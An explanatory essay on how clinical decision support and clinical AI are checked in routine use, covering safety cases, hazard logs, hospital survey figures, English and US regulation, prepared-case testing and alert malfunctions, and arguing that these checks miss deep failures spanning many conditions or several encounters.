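# How clinical AI is checked in routine use, and why the checks miss deep and long-term safety failures

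## Clinical AI, assurance, and safety properties that are deep or span visits

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians or care staff alerts, scores or recommendations about a particular patient. Some of it follows explicit rules written by programmers, and some learns its behaviour from data. Hospitals use it for prescribing, triage and discharge planning. Care organisations use it in social and behavioural care, which covers mental health, substance use and unmet social needs such as food or housing. Newer products write clinical notes, answer telephones and talk with patients.

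An organisation that uses any of these daily has to find out whether the software is safe there and stays safe. It mostly relies on a few routine methods, which work better for some kinds of failure than others. A wrong dose in a single order is fairly easy to find, but a failure that occurs only when six unusual circumstances coincide, or only over four visits in a row, is much harder to find.

### The systems

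Rule-based alerts are the oldest kind of clinical AI. They follow rules that people wrote and that anyone with access can read. For example, suppose a physician orders naproxen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, for a patient who already takes warfarin, which slows blood clotting. The ordering software finds the pair on its list of dangerous combinations and shows a warning, because together they raise the risk of serious bleeding.

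A risk score comes from a statistical or learned model, whose inner workings are usually harder to interpret. Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, consulted a manufacturer whose neural network identifies the patients most likely to need unplanned care. The company's staff then coach those patients in managing their health. Basu, Muralidharan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations*, studied a two-step system for people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. One model selects patients at high risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. At each decision, a second model recommends exactly one of nine options, which include food assistance, housing assistance, substance use support and watchful waiting. When a patient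 has two needs, a person or another system therefore has to keep track of the one that the recommendation leaves out.

Language models, which generate text, now do several jobs in care. An ambient scribe records the consultation and drafts the note. Ekstrom (2026), in *Beyond Time Saved*, describes its three stages: speech recognition, working out who said what, and summarising. Another common use is the draft reply, where a patient writes in to ask whether to keep taking a tablet that causes dizziness, and a model composes an answer for a nurse to edit and send. Clinicians also ask models for advice directly. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built their test of such advice from real electronic consultations, in which a generalist had written to a specialist with a question about a patient. At Sentara Health, a hospital group in Virginia and North Carolina,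 the users are case managers, who arrange meals, transport and housing after a hospital stay. TechTarget's *How Sentara adapted clinical AI for case management* describes a tool that gathers a patient's history from past and current encounters and presents it in plain language, with links back to the chart. (An encounter is one contact between a patient and a care service, such as a visit, a call or a hospital stay.)

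Agents act with less supervision. In November 2026 Amazon's cloud business extended its health-care telephone agents so that they handle incoming patient calls on their own, including scheduling and prescription requests, as Kayser (2026) reported in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*. Some agents also carry information from one contact to the next. *Multicall Memory in an AI Care Agent for Chronic Care Management* (Sanz Ausin, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in an agent that Hippocratic AI runs to telephone older adults with chronic conditions. After each call, a language model goes through the transcript and the stored list of "memories" about the patient. It first overwrites the memories that the conversation has changed, then deletes those that look obsolete or contradicted, adds new ones, and filters out sensitive material such as passwords.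 The agent starts the next call with the updated list.

### Assurance and usefulness

Laher and colleagues use "assurance" to mean the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that a product or service is acceptably safe. These actions usually produce a safety case, which is a documented, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a given application in a given environment. The definition rightly includes the environment, because a model that one hospital has good reason to trust may be used in another with different patients, staffing and record-keeping.

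Evidence that a tool is useful does not show that it is safe. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a study at several American health systems, surveyed clinicians about burnout, the mental effort of writing notes and the time they spent on notes after work, before and 30 days after the scribe was introduced. The results may well justify buying a scribe, but they cannot show whether its notes occasionally omit a penicillin allergy. Ekstrom complains that most evaluations of scribes measure only time and satisfaction. Sanz Ausin and colleagues likewise measured how long patients stayed on the line and how they rated the call, and acknowledge that they could not assess whether the memories were accurate.

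The two kinds of evidence overlap. Basu and colleagues judged their recommender by its estimated effect on emergency visits and hospital stays, which are themselves harms. But an average over thousands of patients can improve while the software fails a few of them in the same way every time.

Manufacturers can switch from one question to the other without noticing. Both companies that Laher and colleagues consulted judged the safety of their models mostly by performance metrics. The maker of the unplanned-care model wanted an area under the curve above 0.80. This metric is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who goes on to need unplanned care than to one who does not, so it measures ranking across the whole population. The company also required that the model miss no patients with extreme outcomes, such as death. Unlike the first requirement, this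 one would be violated by a single missed patient.

### Commission and omission

An error of commission is a wrong statement or action, such as recommending naproxen to the patient on warfarin. An error of omission is a needed action or piece of information that is missing. Wu and colleagues apply this distinction to medical advice, which can recommend an inappropriate action or leave out an appropriate one.

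*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) describes a patient who has taken alprazolam, a benzodiazepine sedative, three times a day for three years. The patient's psychiatrist has retired, the next one has no appointment for six weeks, and the family doctor will not prescribe the drug. Ten days of pills remain, and stopping suddenly can cause seizures. The patient asks how to reduce the dose with what is left. An answer that only warns against stopping suddenly and recommends seeing a psychiatrist contains nothing false, but it omits the plan the patient needs. The paper's reference answer treats a ten-day plan as an emergency bridge, too short for a safe full withdrawal. To capture such omissions, *IatroBench* scores each answer on separate scales for the harm in what it includes and the harm in what it leaves out.

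Omissions are harder to check because the reviewer needs some independent idea of what the note should have contained. A reviewer can point to a wrong dose in a note, but a missing dose leaves nothing to point to. Wu and colleagues had specialists rate a long list of possible actions for each case, so that graders could count what an answer lacked. In daily practice, nobody draws up such a list for every patient.

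### Safety properties and open obligations

A safety property is a statement that something bad never happens, for any input or any sequence of events. The term comes from computer science, and Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, put it in exact form. Treat a run of a system as a sequence of states σ, for instance the contents of a patient's record after each event. A property P is a set of permitted runs. P is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a point i after which no continuation β can repair the damage:

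σ ∉ P ⟹ there is an i such that, for every β, σᵢβ ∉ P

Here σᵢ is the first i states of the run. "The software never recommends naproxen to a patient on warfarin" fits the definition. If the software makes that recommendation on Tuesday, a correction on Wednesday may save the patient, but it can't undo the violation, which happened at an identifiable moment.

"A patient who needs food eventually gets it" is what Alpern and Schneider call a liveness property, which says that something good eventually happens, rather than a safety property. No finite stretch of the record can refute it, because help might still arrive however long the patient has waited. With a deadline, as in "Somebody contacts the patient within 30 days", the requirement becomes a safety property, because a record that reaches day 31 without contact refutes it.

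Many requirements in long-term care combine a safety property, that a need stays on the list until somebody meets it, with a liveness property, that somebody eventually does. The safety property underlies the idea of an open obligation, which is a recorded need, risk or preference that must stay active until an appropriate event resolves it. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of synthetic care rules, uses the term for unmet social needs, a patient's stated treatment preference and maintenance therapy in opioid use disorder. *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (2026) similarly requires every task its agents accept to end in a verified outcome or in an unresolved obligation that people can see.

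The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because software can satisfy it by keeping every food need open forever, even if nobody receives any food. Somebody also has to decide what counts as an appropriate event for closing a need. If sending a referral counts, the property will hold for many people who are still hungry.

### Two measures of depth

Safety properties differ in how much has to happen before they fail. Interaction depth is the number of conditions that must coincide within one encounter to cause a violation. Encounter depth is the number of encounters a violation must span before anyone can see it. A property is deep when its violation needs many conditions or a long sequence of events. No fixed number separates shallow from deep. The count depends partly on how each rule divides up its conditions, so it is better for ranking cases within one set of rules than for comparing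 two hospitals. Three invented examples show the range.

The software recommends naproxen for back pain to a patient on warfarin because nobody entered this contraindicated pair in the list of dangerous combinations. The failure requires only two conditions, back pain and warfarin, so its interaction depth is two. All of it is visible in a single encounter.

**A drug re-enabled past its guard.** This time the pair is on the list, and a guard rule switches naproxen off for anyone who takes warfarin. Later a colleague adds a higher-priority rule for gout. It recommends naproxen when a patient has an acute flare, cannot tolerate colchicine, has diabetes too poorly controlled for steroids, is under 65 and has healthy kidneys. The rule looks sensible by itself, because colchicine and steroids are the usual alternatives. But a patient who meets all five conditions and also takes warfarin gets naproxen,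 because the gout rule overrides the guard. The interaction depth is six, since the software makes this mistake only when all six conditions hold. The depth comes from the number of conditions. The same mechanism can also be shallow, and *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* classes its own example of a re-enabled anti-inflammatory as a shallow case.

A patient tells a nurse that food runs out before the end of the month. The nurse records the need, and the software should keep it open until somebody resolves it. But the software's clean-up routine closes any item nobody has touched for three encounters, so the need can disappear without being resolved.

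| Encounter | What happens | Food need on the record afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clinic visit | The nurse records the need and refers the patient to a food bank | Open |
| 2. Clinic visit | A physician adjusts the blood pressure medication | Open |
| 3. Telephone call | A pharmacist goes through the patient's tablets | Open |
| 4. Clinic visit | A nurse gives a flu vaccination; the clean-up routine runs that night | Closed |
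| 5. Clinic visit | A physician looks at the list of needs and finds it empty | Closed |

The food bank never replied. The violation needs the first four encounters in this order, with no mention of food in the last three, so its encounter depth is four. The safety property it breaks is a cross-encounter property, meaning that it applies to a whole course of care. The violation also involves both kinds of error, because the software wrongly closes an item and nobody offers help from then on.

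### Why no single visit shows the third failure

The first of the five encounters was good care. Few people would expect a physician adjusting medication or a pharmacist on the telephone to settle a question about food, and the need was still on the list during both contacts. The vaccination went as it should. The fatal step happened at night, between two visits, and is not in either visit's note. At the fifth visit, the physician read the list and acted correctly on what it contained.

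Now take a second patient with the same history, except that during the telephone call the pharmacist learned that food parcels were arriving every week and closed the need. At the fifth visit this patient's list is also empty, but correctly so, and the note may match the first patient's word for word. Because only the earlier encounters distinguish the two patients, a reviewer who sees just the fifth visit must give both the same verdict and will be wrong about one of them, however carefully the reviewer reads.

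In principle, the software could get round this problem by storing, with every closed item, the event that resolved it. A reviewer would then notice an item with nothing in that field. The stored event would be only a piece of the history, but many products carry forward much less. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Longitudinal Health AI Agents*, write that most health agents treat each interaction as an isolated query. Where an agent does span several sessions, its designers often reduce the problem to storing and summarising past conversations. Lin and colleagues want the agent also to track unresolved concerns and raise them again without waiting for the patient. The difficulty arises even within one conversation, where a required question may come too late or never. Kulkarni, Lyzhov and colleagues (2026), in *All Required, In Order*, argue that most evaluation methods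 miss this dependence on the full course of the conversation.

### The routine checks

Care organisations use five kinds of check to look for all these failures. In tests with prepared cases, staff or vendors enter invented patients and compare the software's output with the known right answer. Validation on past records runs a model on patients whose outcomes are known, and a silent trial runs it on live patients but hides the output from the people treating them. Monitoring tracks figures from daily use, such as the override rate (the share of displayed alerts that users dismiss without taking the suggested action), and signs of drift, a change in data, patients or practice that makes a model's measured performance out of date. In output review, clinicians or a second language model grade a sample of the notes, replies or recommendations that a system has produced. Incident reporting collects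 the problems that staff, patients and manufacturers noticed and wrote down.

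## Which checks care organisations carry out

The best figures on who carries out these checks come from the American Hospital Association's yearly survey of US hospitals. Since 2023, the survey's information technology supplement has included questions about machine learning and other predictive models. English law requires written safety documents for health software, but there seems to be no comparable count of who produces them.

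### What hospitals report

In the 2024 survey, 71% of hospitals had predictive AI integrated with their electronic health record, up from 66% a year earlier. Among these hospitals, 82% had evaluated at least a few of their models for accuracy, 74% had evaluated at least a few for bias, and 79% had monitored or re-evaluated at least a few after launch. These figures include hospitals that checked only a few of their models, and the shares that checked most of them are much lower.

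| Check, 2024 | All or most models | Some or few models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% |

Only about 3% of hospitals said they did not check accuracy, 5% did not check for bias, and 3% did no monitoring. The "don't know" answers are more worrying, because the association asks the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology to complete the survey. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap. The share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024, and those hospitals cannot easily ask the developer how the models were tested.

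*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports lower figures from the same 2024 survey. In total, 65.6% of hospitals had evaluated most or all of their models for accuracy and 52.9% for bias, and 53.3% monitored most or all of them after launch. The figures are lower because they cover all 1,752 hospitals that used any predictive model, including those that ran models outside the electronic record, and these hospitals evidently check less.

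Both sets of figures imply that about 41% of American hospitals used predictive models and monitored most or all of them in 2024. In one set, 71% of hospitals had integrated models and 58% of those monitored most or all of them. Everson and colleagues found that 76.3% of hospitals used some model and 53.3% of those monitored most or all. The same multiplication for accuracy gives about 50% in both sets.

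Everson and colleagues also found that 32.6% of model-using hospitals applied none of the three practices to most or all of their models. They write that these hospitals followed none of the practices, which is too harsh because the group includes hospitals that had evaluated some of their models.

A *Health Affairs* study of the 2023 survey, as summarised by MedTech Dive, found that 61% of model-using hospitals had evaluated accuracy on local data and 44% had evaluated bias. These figures are probably not comparable with the 82% and 74% for 2024, which count hospitals that evaluated at least one model. They are close to the 2023 shares that Huang and colleagues give for hospitals that evaluated "all or most models", which were 62.6% for accuracy and 45% for bias. Those shares rose to 70.7% and 56.9% in 2024. The share of hospitals that evaluated at least one model for accuracy hardly changed,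 from 80% to 82%.

The improvement was also uneven across hospitals. In 2024, 76% of hospitals in multihospital systems had evaluated most or all of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals, down from 44% in 2023. For monitoring, the figures were 62% and 38%.

All of this evidence comes from hospitals' own reports. About half of hospitals answered the 2024 survey. Analysts gave extra weight to responses from the kinds of hospital that were less likely to reply, but weighting cannot correct exaggerated answers. MedTech Dive noted that publicity about AI and bias may have led some hospitals to overstate how much evaluation they do.

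### What an evaluation could have found

Respondents had to state what share of their models the hospital had evaluated on its own data. The form's examples of accuracy measures were sensitivity, the share of patients with a condition whom the model flags, and specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. The example for bias was whether false alarms are equally common across patient groups. No question covered which kinds of failure the evaluation could detect.

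Suppose one hospital calculates the sensitivity of its sepsis score once, on last year's records, while another also reads the chart of every patient the score missed. Both can truthfully answer "all models". The survey's evaluation questions are about predictive models, so neither answer covers failures that came from written rules, such as the gout rule that re-enabled naproxen or the clean-up routine that closed a food need.

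Knowing that an organisation "validated" its AI doesn't tell us what it checked either. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* reports on interviews with 27 American health-care leaders in May and June 2026. Of the organisations that had deployed AI from outside vendors, 92% said they had evaluated it, but only 44% of the leaders had a dedicated testing environment. Some used "validation" to mean that the tool worked well in the daily routine, while others meant an assessment of accuracy, bias, drift and clinical safety over time. The percentages are rough because there were only 27 interviews, but the difference in meaning probably affects the larger survey too.

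The national figures for language models are weaker still. Everson and colleagues found that 31.5% of hospitals had a language model integrated with the record in 2024, but the survey's questions on evaluation did not cover these models. Hospitals that applied all three practices to most of their predictive models were 12.1 percentage points less likely to be using generative AI already (as opposed to planning to use it in the next year) than hospitals that applied only one. Perhaps hospitals with thorough evaluation take longer to adopt new tools.

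### Whether clinicians stay involved

A starker claim than any in the survey circulated in November 2026. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and early testing, but no study described a formal way for clinicians to continue overseeing the AI after launch.

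Yesil's conclusion that oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live" goes further than the review's finding, which is better evidence about what people publish than about what hospitals do. A study of a model's accuracy may not mention an oversight committee, and a hospital may set one up after the paper is published. Yesil also doesn't name the review's authors or journal, so readers cannot easily check how the reviewers chose the 12 studies or what they counted as formal.

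Still, others who have looked for working examples found few. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes one, an agent inside the health record whose operators combine controlled experiments, scoring rubrics, live clinician feedback, technical monitoring and cost tracking in one continuous system. The agent's developers knew of no earlier published demonstration of that combination. They also cite a review of 35 governance frameworks and observe that accounts of putting one into practice remain rare.

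### Hazard logs and safety cases in England

Two standards govern the safety of health software in England. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that put the software into use. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* calls both standards mandatory and names clinical decision support among the systems they cover. According to the AI and Digital Regulations Service, a company that has followed ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, must still comply with DCB0129 where it applies.

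A manufacturer must appoint a clinical safety officer and set up a process for managing clinical risk. The team then keeps a hazard log, which lists the ways the software could harm a patient. Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, describes the log as a record of each hazard, the controls against it and the supporting evidence. The team uses this material to write the clinical safety case, the argument that the remaining risks are acceptable. After launch, the manufacturer must monitor the software, handle incidents and update the documents with what it learns. The organisation that adopts the software carries out its own risk assessment for its setting.

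Gigiu's main criticism is that the standards were written when systems always produced the same output from the same input. They require a documented process but don't define what counts as evidence that a learned model is transparent, or that it stays stable as data change. Two teams could therefore both comply while one supplies much stronger evidence than the other.

NHS England is revising the rules. According to its *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, a public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, and the responses will inform the new versions. One related requirement has already been relaxed. Suppliers that sell digital products to the NHS fill in an assessment form, which was replaced with a new version on 6 April 2026. HTN's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria refreshed* (2026) reports that the safety officer named on the form no longer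 has to complete training provided by NHS Digital.

These standards matter more for products that device law does not cover. In July 2026 the MHRA (2026), the British regulator of medicines and medical devices, confirmed that an ambient scribe is not a medical device if it only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests codes for a clinician to review. A scribe is a medical device if it supports diagnosis or places orders without review. A scribe that no device regulator has assessed can therefore omit a patient's penicillin allergy.

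Device regulation is also due to change. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the UK government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in health care. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* describes the change as a move from relying heavily on the first approval towards monitoring throughout a product's life. One recommendation is that contracts state whether the manufacturer or the care provider is responsible for each risk control.

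It is hard to say how many organisations comply with the existing standards. In January 2025 a council of clinical safety officers warned that health-care organisations' past failure to comply could endanger patients, according to a news item carried by Mediformatica. The officers are well placed to know, but their warning does not show how common non-compliance is. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps*, published in September 2026, comes somewhat closer to measuring compliance by applying a readiness checklist in retrospect to two AI deployments in the NHS. The items on data governance and procurement were fairly complete at launch, but those on staff readiness, local validation, and rules for monitoring or stopping the software were less complete. Two deployments are a very small sample, and the study did not test whether different assessors would have given the same scores.

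### One entry in a hazard log

Gigiu illustrates the process with a simulated early-warning model for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. An analysis of its inputs shows that the model relies too heavily on age and white blood cell count and too little on lactate and breathing rate, so it may miss patients with unusual symptoms. The team records the problem, the possible harm and a proposed remedy in the hazard log. It then retrains the model, files a new analysis in the safety case and schedules repeat analyses. The team can find this hazard by adding up how much each input influenced the model's predictions, without following any patient from one visit to the next.

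The food need from the earlier example is harder. Suppose a clinic rates each hazard's severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two ratings. It accepts hazards that score up to 5, accepts those that score from 6 to 12 if it reviews them regularly, and switches off any function with a hazard that scores higher. The scale and the figures below are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
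| Hazard | The software closes a food need that nobody has met |
| Cause | A nightly routine closes any item that nobody has touched for three encounters |
| Possible harm | A patient on insulin goes without food and has a severe drop in blood sugar |
| Severity | 4 |
| Likelihood, first estimate | 1, because nobody has reported a case |
| First score | 4 × 1 = 4, acceptable |
| Likelihood after a search of the records | 4, because the routine closed 60 unmet food needs last year, 9 of them for patients on insulin |
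| Revised score | 4 × 4 = 16, too high |
| New control | The routine may close an item only if somebody has recorded an event that resolved it |
| Remaining likelihood | 2, because staff may still record a referral as if it were food |
| Remaining score | 4 × 2 = 8, acceptable with regular review |

The severity stays the same throughout, so the verdict depends entirely on the likelihood. The first estimate was low because no one had complained, but a lack of complaints means little with this kind of failure, since the physician at the fifth visit saw an empty list and had no reason to report anything. The higher estimate came only from a search across several encounters for each patient, and a team has no reason to run that search until it suspects the hazard.

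The log's format allows this hazard to be recorded, but somebody has to think of it first. The manufacturer knows about the clean-up routine but may not know how often patients come to this clinic about unrelated matters, while the clinic knows its patients' visits but may never have heard of the routine. DCB0129 and DCB0160 require a risk assessment from each of them, and both assessments can look complete even though neither covers the combination. The hazard is likely to be found only if someone follows an imaginary patient through several visits and asks what the software does in between.

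With the naproxen failure and its six conditions, the log would go wrong in a different way. Most teams would think of "recommends a drug that is dangerous with warfarin", enter the guard rule as the control, and give the entry a low score because they believe the guard works. The log would then contain the right hazard but rest on a mistaken belief about the control. More discussion is unlikely to correct that belief, so somebody would have to test the rules together.

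### Clearance and disclosure in the United States

American rules divide the work among several agencies, as Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026) describe in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI-enabled medical devices before they go on sale. The federal health IT office certifies record software and requires disclosures about predictive decision support. The agency that runs Medicare influences hospitals through its conditions of participation, quality reporting and payment. No single body follows a product from approval through years of use, and Conteh and colleagues list surveillance after products go on sale as one of the four main gaps.

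The disclosure rule is the most relevant to everyday decision support. Companies that sell health IT must disclose how they validated a predictive tool and what they did to reduce bias. MedTech Dive notes that this includes tools that are not regulated as medical devices. But the duty falls on the company, so a hospital can read how the vendor tested the model on other patients and then decide whether to repeat the test on its own patients.

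FDA clearance is weaker evidence than many buyers may assume. Under the common 510(k) route, a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* describes a study of all 1,357 AI-enabled devices cleared up to 5 December 2025. The researchers linked 34 of them to registered prospective trials, and found only three that had been evaluated for outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, warns buyers not to treat market authorisation as sufficient evidence that a product is safe in their own setting.

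The FDA also allows manufacturers to modify a model under a predetermined change control plan, which sets out the intended changes and their limits. This is sensible for software that improves with new data, but it complicates local checking. A hospital that evaluated a model in March may be running a modified version by October that the March evaluation didn't cover.

The agency was still consulting on generative AI devices in late 2026, taking comments until 19 October on a discussion paper about assessing them before and after sale. Professional bodies have moved faster but cannot compel anyone to follow their guidance. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, issued voluntary joint guidance in September 2025. On 13 October 2026 the American Medical Association released a framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions.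 Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* describes it as non-binding too. Its central idea is that an agent should earn authority through evidence and keep it by performing well, so a provider has to keep reassessing what the agent may do.

### Outside the hospital

The American survey figures cover only general acute care hospitals, so they leave out community mental health clinics, addiction services, Medicaid health plans, and the organisations that arrange food or housing. Conteh and colleagues' review also excluded settings that offer only outpatient care. These omissions make cross-encounter failures harder to study, because much of the care that lasts months or years takes place in the omitted settings.

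Medicaid appears in the survey data only indirectly. Everson and colleagues found that the 20% of hospitals with the highest share of Medicaid patients were 4.9 percentage points less likely than others to use generative AI or plan to use it within a year. This finding is about hospitals and doesn't show how a Medicaid programme checks a tool such as the recommender that Basu and colleagues studied.

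In addiction care, *Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management* describes governance as underdeveloped compared with fields such as radiology. The clearest screening success it identifies is at University of Wisconsin Health, which validated a model on outside data and across racial groups before using it to find hospital inpatients at risk of opioid use disorder. In a study of more than 51,000 hospitalised adults, the screener did about as well as clinicians alone at prompting specialist consultations. A community clinic that sees the same people after discharge would have to do its own validation, usually with far fewer staff.

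Mental health services face the same shortage. *Responsible and innovative AI for mental health care* lists what safe deployment takes, including protected time for clinical leaders, technical and legal expertise, and people to manage vendors. These are expensive and scarce, so the paper suggests that smaller services will need shared templates and regional help with validation. For AI that talks with clients between therapy sessions, *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) advises professionals to find out how often a human reviews the conversations, how the reviewers select them, and what happens when they find a problem. A therapist who refers clients to such a product may not know any of this.

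English law distinguishes less between hospitals and other care. Patient Safety Learning's *NHS England review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* notes that the two standards cover adult social care as well as the NHS. A small care provider that installs decision support software therefore has to assess and manage the software's clinical risks, as a large hospital does. There seems to be no survey of how many such providers keep a hazard log.

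## Testing with prepared and random cases before release

To check the warfarin guard, a tester creates a fictional patient in a copy of the record system, adds warfarin to the medication list and orders naproxen. The test passes if the warning appears. The tester then orders naproxen for a second patient who takes no other drugs, and this test passes only if no warning appears. Testers collect many such cases in a suite and rerun the whole suite after each change to the software, a practice programmers call regression testing.

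*Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* (Basit, Baldwin and colleagues, 2018) describes how a medical centre in Dallas tested one alert. A stroke can impair swallowing, so a patient who takes a tablet may inhale it. Emergency nurses wanted a warning if they were about to give an oral drug to a patient with a suspected stroke who had not yet had a swallowing test. Before building the alert, the team wrote tables specifying who should see it, what should trigger it, which facts it should check, and what should happen after the nurse responds. A program then compared the tables with the alert's settings in the record system's database. At first every test failed because the alert had not been built. Later, a test found a setting of 2 hours where the table required 24, which would have made the alert keep reappearing for patients whom a clinician had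 already cleared to swallow tablets.

The centre's full suite of tests ran 6,126 checks in under three minutes, but an analyst needed between 15 minutes and an hour to prepare each test.

The stroke alert passed all its tests, but in a silent trial on live patients it failed to fire for some who should have triggered it. The rule looked for scheduled oral drugs, but emergency departments often order drugs "as needed". Rerunning the tests could not have exposed this mistake, because they compared the alert with a specification that had the same gap.

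### The Leapfrog test

Many American hospitals also take a standard test from the Leapfrog Group, an outside organisation that surveys hospitals about safety and publishes the results. The hospital downloads a set of test patients and medication orders. Staff enter the patients into the hospital's own system as if they were being admitted, and a clinician who knows the system places the orders and writes down every warning that appears. The hospital reports the system's responses and immediately receives a score, the percentage of correct alerts.

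According to Leapfrog Group's *Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2026), a hospital meets Leapfrog's standard if it enters at least 85% of inpatient medication orders through a computerized system and, in a test, that system alerts prescribers to at least 60% of common, serious prescribing errors. A hospital can therefore meet the standard even if its system misses 40% of the dangerous orders in the test.

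A hospital could raise its score by switching on every possible warning, so the test includes orders that should not produce any. According to Leapfrog Group's *Guidance for the 2025 Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool* (2025), a hospital that reports warnings for these orders is publicly labeled "Incomplete Evaluation" and must wait 120 days to try again. A separate category covers trivial drug combinations, where interrupting prescribers with an alert would only lead them to ignore alerts.

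The guidance also gives an example of each kind of dangerous order:

| Category | Example | What the software must combine |
|---|---|---|
| Drug combination | Clonazepam with lorazepam, two sedatives of the same class | The order and one other drug |
| Excessive dose | Ten times the normal dose of digoxin, a heart drug | The drug and its dose |
| Diagnosis | A non-selective beta blocker for a patient with asthma | The order and one diagnosis |
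| Age | Diazepam for a patient over 65 | The order and the patient's age |
| Laboratory result | Nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic, for a patient with severe kidney failure | The order and one result |

Nearly all of these examples have an interaction depth of two. This is reasonable for a test of common errors, and almost all the scenarios come from real cases in which patients were injured or died. But a perfect score is little evidence about failures like the gout rule, which re-enabled naproxen only when six conditions were met at once.

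Hospitals did badly for years even at a depth of two. Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020), in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, analysed the results of 2,314 hospitals from 2009 to 2018 and found that the average score rose from 53.9% to 65.6%. On the checks that the test's designers classed as basic (allergies, drug pairs and single doses), the average rose from 69.8% to 85.6%. On the advanced checks, most of which need a diagnosis, a laboratory result or the patient's age, it rose from 29.6% to only 46.1%. In 2018, the software caught 98.4% of the allergy errors but only 33.2% of the drugs that were dangerous because of a diagnosis.

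These results are eight years old, so they are not a reliable description of today's hospitals. Even then, they probably made American hospitals look better than they were, because the hospitals that volunteered for the test were likely to care more about safety than the rest. The study also counted only the better score when a hospital took the test twice in a year.

Comparing products is still useful. Each of the nine leading record systems had at least one hospital with a perfect score, yet the choice of vendor explained only about 10% of the variation in scores. Much of the difference seems to come from how each hospital sets up and maintains the software, so even a hospital that buys a well-tested product has to test its own copy.

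Classen and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which each 5% increase in the score was associated with about four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions. The software may not explain the difference, because hospitals with better software may also have better pharmacists.

### Alerts that break after release

An alert can pass its tests and stop working years later. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four such faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Health Data Management's *Malfunctions are common with clinical decision support systems* describes them. An upgrade of the record software set off many false alerts. A fault in an outside drug classification system made an alert suggest antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin, to patients already taking one. Somebody accidentally edited the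 rule for lead screening in children, and the alert stopped. The fourth alert reminded doctors to test thyroid function in patients on amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. It failed when another system's internal code for amiodarone changed.

The amiodarone alert was broken from 2009 until staff noticed in February 2013, according to the consultancy ThinkReliability. Rerunning a test of the alert after the code changed would have revealed the fault within minutes. But the code was changed in another system, and the people who changed it may not have known that the alert depended on it. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* (Prictor, 2022) quotes a clinician who calls regression testing for every such outside change "a daunting task".

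Faults like these are common. In the survey that accompanied the Boston cases, 27 of 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospitals' clinical software, reported at least one malfunction. Most respondents' organisations had had one within the past year, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, a US government summary of the work. The survey was small, but *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) found the same patterns elsewhere. It collected 68 cases from 14 American sites and traced them to changed codes, upgrades, moves between computing environments, and rules that were badly conceived or built.

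Some changes remove a whole class of alerts. A Korean emergency department replaced the commercial drug database behind its alerts with a cheaper one with more frequent updates. *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system* notes that the new database covered fewer drugs and had no alerts for duplicate drugs or for drugs that conflict with a diagnosis. A hospital that reran its old test suite after such a switch would see many failures at once and could then decide whether to accept the loss.

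Rerunning old tests doesn't catch errors caused by something that didn't exist when the tests were written. Varenicline is a tablet that helps people stop smoking. One organisation had an alert for smokers who were not taking any drug to help them quit. The alert relied on a value set, which is a list of codes that the software treats as one concept. The list named varenicline without specifying the tablet. In 2021 American regulators approved varenicline as a nasal spray for dry eyes, and the spray was automatically added to the list. The alert then did not fire for smokers who used the spray, because the software counted them as already taking a drug to help them quit. The old tests would still have passed, because none of their test patients used the spray.

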